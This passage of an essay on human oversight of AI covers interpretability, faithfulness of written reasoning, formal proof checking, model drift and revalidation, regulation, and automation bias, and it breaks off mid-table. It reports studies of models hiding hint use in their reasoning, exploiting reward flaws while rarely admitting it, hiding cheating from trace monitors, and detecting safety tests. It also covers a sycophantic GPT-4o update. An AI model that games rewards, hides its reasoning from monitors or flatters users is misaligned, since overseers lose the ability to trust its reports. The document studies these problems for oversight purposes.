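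These results make single neurons look much more useful, but it is easy to read too much into the figures. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata calls the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary, and that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose.

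Nanda also objects that even perfect labels for every neuron would leave it unclear how neurons work together. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might do something quite different when another neuron is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and larger groups add many more combinations.

An overseer could already make use of partial understanding. After an incident, a developer can see which parts of the network were active, form a hypothesis, and test it by suppressing those parts and running the case again. Anthropic has also built natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish summary of that work, says that during safety tests the tool's output suggested that two Claude models had detected the tests more often than their responses showed. An auditor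 who learns this has good reason to distrust the test results. But the descriptions can be wrong, because a trained network generates them.

Nobody can yet use these methods to certify that a model has no harmful tendencies, because the dangerous part might be in what remains unexplained. If the sample is representative, about 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons still have no single main meaning. The methods also don't help much with individual decisions. A radiologist with a queue of scans has no time to study activations, so the work would fall to systemic overseers who have access to the model's internals. Secrecy then becomes a problem again, because a hospital can't examine a network if the vendor won't give it access.

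### Can an overseer trust written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than a list of activations. It is faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Researchers have tested faithfulness by introducing an influence on the output and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its reasoning traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The traces that left out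 the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring could earn a high reward. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Tests for unfaithfulness that don't plant anything find much lower rates. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Clear signs of such rationalising appeared at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This method can catch only biases that lead to contradictions, so the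 low rates don't show that the other traces were faithful. All these models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted probably depends on whether the model needs it to do the task. A model can choose an answer because of a hint without writing anything down, so the reasoning it writes can give a different explanation. For a long calculation, the model may have to use the text as working memory. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They found that on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models had trouble hiding what they were doing unless they got substantial help.

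A model's reasoning trace is better evidence of misbehaviour than of good behaviour. If a coding agent's trace describes deleting a test because the code can't pass it, somebody should step in, but an overseer learns little from a trace that looks innocent. Developers can also spoil this evidence by training on it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at OpenAI in which a model was penalised whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but its traces stopped showing it.

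### Checking the result instead

People may be able to oversee a system they don't understand if they can check its results. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, recall that when FORTRAN automated the writing of machine code in the 1950s, engineers gradually moved from inspecting each instruction to testing the translation and proving things about it. They add that the comparison has limits, because an AI agent has to guess what its user wants and may alter its own tests.

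Checking results works best when the result is a mathematical proof that a machine can check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Many projects already used fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned these tests into precise mathematical statements, roughly that no input allowed by the test can make the program crash. It then wrote proofs about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. A proof covers every input its statement describes, including those a fuzz test never tries. One bug found in an image decoder needed an input of about 64 megabytes to trigger, which random testing could easily miss.

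The proofs totalled about 180 million lines for 239 entry points into the libraries, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines. A person spending ten seconds on each line would need nearly 1,700 hours to read one, but nobody has to read them because Rocq, a separate program, checked them.

A proof checker takes a statement, a set of definitions and a proposed proof, and checks whether each step follows from the definitions or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, it rejects the proof. The check is mechanical even when finding the proof takes great ingenuity, and it doesn't depend on whether the argument is comprehensible. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will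 reject the nonsense and the model can try again.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out these proofs, because Claude only had to prove the statement for individual programs and could fix a program if a bug made the statement false.

Mathematicians have also had to accept a result they cannot check by reading. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could read and understand that much code, but Lean's developers ran it through the checker and said they were fully confident in the result. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* (2026) adds that the Lean community also confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the standard statement of the hypothesis.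 People can make that comparison themselves because the statement is short.

Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that human oversight could stay constant as the amount of AI-written code grows if people write one general rule for what counts as correct on a type of task and machines check every output against it. Its example is translating code from Rocq into Lean, where a correct translation must mean the same as the original. This comes close to complete oversight of one property, except that a machine does the checking and people understand only the rule.

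### What people still have to trust

Someone has to get the specification right, which is the formal statement of what the program should do. A program can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous if the specification leaves something out. Tolmach and Klaus say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but an Anthropic experiment on finding bugs supports their claim.

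Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 software containing 21 known logic bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. In one method, the model argued informally that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. In another method, the model reviewed the code as an agent and found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it. Knowing what the software was supposed to do therefore made a large difference. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, but that wouldn't obviously explain the gap.

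A proof about software also relies on a mathematical model of the machine. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits Anthropic and Theorem with reducing this reliance by verifying compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Their proofs still depend on descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, and they cover only single-threaded programs. Keles wants people to say which properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". The Ethereum Foundation does something similar for one verified virtual machine by listing its assumptions, including that the official processor specification was translated accurately.

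A proof checker can itself have a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, was false, and Lean accepted it. Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept the statement "False", from which any statement can be proved. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report, traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small core that verifies proofs. The developers released a fix the day they received the bug report. Running a proof through several independently written kernels reduces this risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

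People still have a lot to check, but it is far less than 180 million lines, and it does not change while they read it. An opaque process for finding the proof does no harm as long as people can inspect the specification, the machine model and the checker.

### Why a hiring decision has no certificate

Nobody can specify "the right person to hire" in a way that a checker could test against an application. Employers disagree about what makes a good employee, and nobody can deduce from an application whether the applicant will be one. Treatment decisions have the same problem, because the best treatment depends on unrecorded facts about the patient and on how the patient weighs, say, a longer life against side effects.

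Overseers can check only some of an AI system's decisions by waiting for the outcome. A later scan can show that a CT tool missed a bleed. But an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and a doctor never sees how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. Comparing groups of similar cases may show that a system does well on average, but not that it was right about a particular person.

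Proofs can still cover parts of such a system. A developer might prove that a dosing program never recommends more than a set maximum, or that a hiring program gives the same score when only the applicant's name changes. Both proofs would be useful, but a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for the patient, and a school or an address may reveal the same information as a name. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers of even ordinary software can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use it.

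### When the evidence comes from software too

Many results fall between a proof and a hiring decision, in that someone could check them but can't see them directly. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice where AI agents had written the software under an operator with no formal training in software engineering. They interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records. The software handled scheduling and payroll and helped with clinical notes. The operator couldn't usefully review the code, so she kept control by approving plans, trying changes in a private copy of the system and deciding what went live. The agents also had no access to production data.

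This worked well for things she could see. If a scheduling page misbehaved, she could find out by using it. But she depended on reports from other software to know whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished.

Several of the reports were misleading. Some backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not whether a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and 76 passed, it would show 95% instead of 76%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted the practice's operations by repeatedly trying to repair it.

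The operator's check of the results was really a check of one program's account of another, and that account was about as opaque to her as the code. Reviews by separate AI agents helped, but Ferris and Bonilla note that the reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they might have shared its blind spots. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they test for what the user wanted.

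Rocq's result also comes from software, but it deserves more trust because the checker existed before the proofs, follows fixed rules and tests exactly the statement that people can read. The backup monitors had none of these advantages, but the operator tested some of her checks by having the agents recreate a failure on purpose and confirming that the relevant check caught it. The most direct test of a backup would be to restore it and open the files, which takes patience but no knowledge of how the software works.

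## What happens to oversight when the system keeps changing?

Restoring a backup shows that the backup software worked that day. If an agent rewrites the software overnight, someone has to restore another backup to know whether it still works. Most knowledge about an AI system similarly goes out of date when the system changes. Test results describe the version tested, on the kinds of cases used. Instructions for use describe what the system is for and where it is unreliable. Experienced overseers also have a sense of where the system tends to go wrong, which may not be written down. A change can make any of this out of date, and the people who rely on it don't always hear about the change.

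### Who knows about a change

Drift isn't announced because nobody decides on it. If a hospital buys new scanners, its staff may not realize that the change could affect the CT tool, and the tool's vendor may never hear about it. The tool's test results still hold for scans from the old machines but may be a poor guide to how it performs on the new ones. The radiologist's sense of the tool's errors is probably still partly right, but the tool may now make other mistakes too. Any instructions that name the scanners the tool works with need revising.

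Sometimes the customer retrains a model and therefore knows that it has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical retailer whose HR department periodically retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications. The system's purpose stays the same, so most of the instructions for use would too. But its performance may shift slightly across demographic groups, which makes the earlier test results doubtful. The recruiters who read its rankings might not know that it had been retrained.

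When a vendor replaces a model with a new version, customers may learn of it from the version number. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers also update models under unchanged names. The customer may also have no direct dealings with the model's provider. The company that sold the retailer its hiring system, for example, might have built it on another company's language model and might later switch to a newer one. The new model can differ from the old one in any respect, so old test results are weak evidence about it, stated limitations may be wrong, and the overseer has to relearn where it makes errors.

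People can change a system's behaviour without touching the model. The retailer's HR department could lower the cut-off for its shortlist through a settings page, and the vendor might not know. A new tool can matter more than a new model. If an agent that could only read email gains the ability to send it, no earlier test covers the messages it might send, and the overseer's existing instructions don't cover how to supervise sending. What the overseer knows about the agent's mistakes in reading may still be right, but it is no longer enough to supervise everything the agent does.

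Memory is unusual because it changes through ordinary use. A chatbot that stores facts about its users gradually becomes a slightly different system for each of them. Users probably don't know how their past conversations affect the next answer, and a developer who tests the chatbot with an empty memory is testing a different system from the one long-standing users have.

An update to one vendor's system can also cause drift in another's. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, making it more accurate for the elderly. The second system hasn't changed, but the scores it receives now mean something different from those used to validate it, so its alarms may get worse, and its vendor would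 have no obvious way of knowing.

### How a better model can produce worse decisions

Software engineers call an update to a program backward compatible if older software that relies on the program still works afterwards. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to people who rely on an AI system's advice. Its compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors.

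Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. Its user has learned exactly which 200 it gets wrong and handles those personally, getting 90% right, so 20 errors remain. Then the vendor releases a model that is right on 850 cases. The new model gets 110 of those 200 right, but it gets 60 of the original 800 wrong. It is still right on the other 740, so its compatibility score is 740/800, or 92.5%.

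| | Old model | New model, same habits | New model, user has relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| Cases the user handles personally | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Wrong advice the user accepts | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| The user's own errors | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Errors left | 20 | 80 | 15 |

The model makes 50 fewer errors than before, but the user and model together make 60 more. The 110 new right answers don't help a user who still does those cases by hand, while the 60 new errors all add to the combined total. Even a model that was right on 990 cases would leave 30 errors instead of 20 if its ten mistakes all fell among the 800 cases the old model got right.

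The example assumes that the user knew the old model perfectly. Someone who accepted all of the model's advice would have made 150 errors after the update instead of 200. So an incompatible update does the most damage to the people who knew the old version best, and they are also the people an organisation would want as overseers.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game where paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

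After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than with no update until they had relearned where Marvin failed. The workers saw their reward after every round, which must have made relearning much easier. A recruiter who never finds out how rejected applicants would have done could keep relying on old habits indefinitely.

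The researchers also retrained simple models that predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, increasing the number of training examples from 200 to 5,000. Performance improved every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Routine updates probably score higher, since few involve 25 times as much data.

Developers can train a new version of a model to be compatible with the old one. Training normally penalises a model for its errors regardless of what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for errors on cases the old model got right. Moderate weights improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users, who may have learned different things about the same model.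 *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses image classifiers that have to learn new categories, which can make them less certain about old ones. These methods all require control over training, so a hospital that only rents a model can ask for a compatible update but can't make one itself.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

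The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

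OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the other results. None of the tests it used to make that decision specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

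The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

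Users could not easily tell that the system had changed. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, and its release notes lacked enough detail about what was different. The company promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain known limitations even when an update seems small.

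The episode is evidence that people can oversee a changing system, because they noticed a fault and reversed it in a few days. But they did this after full release, the fault was easy to notice in ordinary conversation, and they still had a working earlier version. If a system had started missing more bleeds, people would probably have taken much longer to notice.

### How much versions differ

More recent measurements suggest that an update normally makes a model worse at some things even when it is an improvement overall. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a right answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels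 1,000 times and found no false changes.

GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on average in all three subjects. In difficult mathematics, its score rose by 7.3 points, but it did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. In following detailed instructions, its score rose by 1.9 points; it did better on 11.3% of the questions and worse on 8.3%. The tests were chosen to be neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so performance on everyday tasks may change less, for better or worse.

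Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but barely lowered it under looser scoring that allowed differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

The size of the loss also depends on the task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Individual judgments changed substantially in all six model families, even where overall agreement improved. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of just 2.3% with one grading prompt, but a different prompt led to much higher rates for nearly all families. A vendor's assurance that an update is compatible is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with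 a customer's own instructions.

Overseers can't count on changes continuing in the same direction either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of models that mark essays. Harshness changed in all five comparisons, as the researchers had expected. A standard measure of agreement mostly changed too, though they had expected it to stay about the same. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, agreement improved from version 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6. A school that had learned to correct for one version's harshness would have to work out the correction again after each update.

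All of these comparisons involve versions with different names. Kaplan describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, which the provider can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Kaplan's own experiments show how a test can miss such a shift. He trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of the models normally reasons before it answers, and its answers looked as good as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could expose a fault that the safety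 tests never found. Kaplan caused these changes on purpose, so his results don't show how often ordinary updates cause them, but they are a good reason to test a system with the settings people will use.

### The cost of revalidation

Revalidation means testing a changed system again before relying on earlier evidence about it. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 0.1%. It needs to test about 3,000 random cases and find no errors, because a tool with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing that test. If the vendor updates the tool every fortnight, revalidating it after every update takes about 78,000 cases a year. At two minutes per case, a reviewer would need 2,600 hours, well over a full-time job.

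Those 3,000 cases are enough only if the tool makes no errors. A single error raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the hospital would then need roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no second error, to get back below 0.1%. A tool with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 22% of the time, so the hospital would often have to keep testing a tool that was good enough. If it wanted the same assurance for each of three types of scanner, it would need three times as many cases.

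A less strict target requires much less testing. The 300 error-free cases needed for a bound of 1% would come to 7,800 a year. But whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does, not on the vendor's release schedule.

The hospital can save a lot of work by reusing test cases, even when it can't reuse results, because the correct diagnosis for a scan doesn't change when the tool does. Once experts have established the answers for 3,000 scans, testing a new version on them takes computing time but very little staff time. The set becomes outdated if patients or scanners change. It also becomes less useful if the vendor keeps adjusting the tool until it passes, because the tool may then do better on those scans than on others.

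Comparing the two versions can bound the new version's error rate without any new diagnoses. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ. If the old error rate is below 0.1% and the versions agree on 3,000 fresh scans, the hospital can be at least 90% confident that the new error rate is below 0.2%. The bounds on the old error rate and on the disagreement rate each have a 5% chance of failing. If the versions disagree on a few scans, experts need to read only those. This works best for tools with a small set of possible outputs, since two language models can word the same correct answer differently. The old version must also still be available, and its error rate must not have drifted.

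Old results remain valid when a change can't affect behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of new hardware or a more efficient way to carry out the same computations. Results about a separate part of a system can also remain valid when another part changes. If a few lines of ordinary code cap the dose that an AI system may recommend, a proof about the cap still holds after someone replaces the model, as long as the code and its connection to the model stay the same.

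It is much harder to reuse results for part of a neural network, because retraining the network for one task can alter its behaviour on others. In principle, one could work out beforehand how far a given amount of retraining can change a model, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon. For now, people have to make the change and then check how the model behaves.

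### What customers and vendors can do

The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed version. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can do this for as long as it likes, but it will miss improvements and security fixes. Customers who rent a model have less choice. Xu and Wu note that vendors retire models on published schedules, after which customers must move to a successor or lose access. A fixed version doesn't prevent drift, and a hosted service may still change because the vendor can separately update the software that runs the model.

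Regression tests check whether a new version still does what the old one did. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests organising them by type of risk and checking requirements such as output format as well as correctness. In the paper's small manual trial with Claude models, some versions added unwanted explanations or wrote in the wrong programming language. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next, which the paper interprets as a sign of unannounced changes to the infrastructure.

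That failure could also have been chance, because language models give different answers to the same question. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged questions. Repeating each question reduces these errors but multiplies the number of queries.

It would help to know in advance which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several possible warning signs on six benchmarks and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the old and new versions worked better. The paper also sketches a system that falls back on the old version when a case looks risky, which again requires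 keeping the old version running.

Vendors can release an update to a small share of users first, which limits the harm if the update goes wrong. The GPT-4o trial shows that this works only if the vendor measures the right thing. Small trials, like small samples of decisions, also tend to miss rare faults.

A change notice warns overseers to be more careful for a while, but to be really useful it has to specify where the errors have moved. In the worked example, a notice that "accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%" would be true, but a user who relied on it might check even less. A radiologist would know where to look after reading that "the new version makes more mistakes on small calcifications." The vendor can write that only after comparing the versions case by case, so useful notices depend on good regression tests.

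Of these remedies, only monitoring also catches drift, but it is easy to monitor the wrong number. Suppose the answers in the worked example are yes or no, and a safety officer counts how often the user's final answer differs from the model's. With the old model, the count is 180 in 1,000 cases, because the user corrects 180 of the model's 200 errors. With the new model and the same habits, the count is about 92, because the model now gets many of the user's own cases right. The officer would see overrides fall by half and could reasonably conclude that the tool had improved, even though the number of errors in the final answers had quadrupled.

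The missing errors are all among the 800 answers that the user accepted. Of these, 60 (7.5%) are now wrong, whereas none were before the update. Someone who checked 40 of them at random would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one new error, although they would still have to recognise it. A short audit like this takes much less work than full revalidation. It can't establish that the error rate is very low, but it can quickly reveal that an update has introduced a common error.

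### Change control plans in the United States

Regulators of medical devices have to decide which changes need a new review. If every update needed one, manufacturers would put off improvements, but without any new reviews a device could gradually become something nobody had assessed. The FDA addresses this by letting a manufacturer ask for approval of future changes when it submits the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

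The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The guidance only makes recommendations, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

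The modifications have to be specific enough to verify, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Manufacturers should also say whether updates will install automatically and whether every site will get the same version, and they should state on the device's label that it has such a plan. A change outside the plan or a departure from its testing protocol needs a new submission, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

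For the CT tool, a plan might let the vendor release a version retrained on scans from new scanners only if that version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of scans kept out of its training data. This avoids the difficulty that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. Nobody has to predict how retraining will alter the network, because the plan only fixes the test that the new version must pass.

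The test therefore matters most. If a plan required only that accuracy not fall, the update in the worked example would pass easily, with 850 right answers against 800. A manufacturer could also limit new errors on cases that the previous version got right. This would protect radiologists who had learned to work with the old version, and the extra cost should be small because the same test scans would be used.

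### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also lets providers plan for change. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system should then count as a new one and be assessed again. A system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed at the start.

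CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. But it is hard to show which aspects those are after any neural network has been retrained.

Under the Act, a customer or anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's obligations. CERRE's retailer would probably become the provider if it started using its hiring system to judge employees for promotion and added an analysis of video recordings. Routine retraining, a lower cut-off for the shortlist and a vendor's replacement of the underlying language model are harder to classify. Much depends on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to define its scope broadly.

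These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and is in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The regulation postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. When CERRE's paper came out in June 2026, the Commission was still working on guidelines about what counts as substantial.

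CERRE wants those guidelines to exempt routine updates, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.) It recognises that many small updates could add up to a large change without any of them being substantial, and suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments of their combined effect. That seems sensible, since an overseer has to deal with the current system, however many updates produced it.

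The Act has few rules on who must tell whom about a change. CERRE finds that a third party that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to see what they do with its system. In the case of the linked hospital systems, perhaps neither vendor would have to reassess the alarms. The first vendor's recalibration would probably not count as a substantial modification if its plan covered it, and the second vendor hasn't modified anything. Probably only the hospital could notice that the alarms had got worse, and only if it was checking them.

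## How strong is the evidence that people overtrust AI advice?

Even if the hospital checks whether its alarms have become less accurate, ward staff still have to disagree with the wrong ones. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability on the task warrants. Experiments show fairly convincingly that wrong advice from a machine makes people's decisions worse, and that expertise doesn't fully protect them. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this happens at work, and they don't show that people trust AI too much in general. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that people both over-rely and under-rely on algorithms, and that researchers still debate the evidence.

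### From cockpits to AI advice

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants monitored gauges on their own and others did so with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, even though they could see the same gauges.

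Participants with the aid made errors of omission, in which they missed an event because the aid didn't mention it, and errors of commission, in which they followed the aid's wrong advice. A radiologist makes an omission error if they overlook a bleed because the CT tool didn't flag it, and a commission error if they report a bleed because the tool flagged a calcification as one. Both fit Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, which is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*).

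Complacency is a failure to monitor a tool, and it can occur without any error. A radiologist who stops reading the scans that the tool has cleared is complacent even if the tool is always right. A radiologist can also study a flagged scan carefully and still be swayed by the tool's wrong diagnosis, which is an example of automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. They linked complacency to doing several tasks at once, and found both problems in experts as well as novices.

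Most of the recent experiments with language models deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it, so they mainly measure commission errors. They are less informative about missed bleeds, where the tool gives no advice to reject.

### Telling errors apart and objecting to them

An overseer might accept a wrong output because they can't tell it is wrong, or because they have doubts but don't act on them. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for judgments based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

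In this setting, a hit is an objection to a wrong output and a false alarm is an objection to a right one. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to, and F the share of right outputs that they object to. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence of a problem they need before objecting. A positive c means they are reluctant to object. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

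Suppose Ana objects to 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, so her d′ is about 1.68 and her c is 0. Ben objects to 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so his d′ is about 1.64 and his c is about 0.82. Ben can tell wrong outputs from right ones almost as well as Ana, but he objects far less often. A researcher who measured only how often they followed wrong advice would get 50% for Ben and 20% for Ana, and might conclude that Ben had poorer judgment.

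Whether Ben objects too rarely depends on how often the system is wrong. The table assumes that the system produces 1,000 outputs and that every objection reverses the output, so objecting to a correct one produces a false override.

| | Wrong decisions if 10% of outputs are wrong | Wrong decisions if 50% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 100 | 500 |
| Ana | 200 (20 missed, 180 false overrides) | 200 (100 missed, 100 false overrides) |
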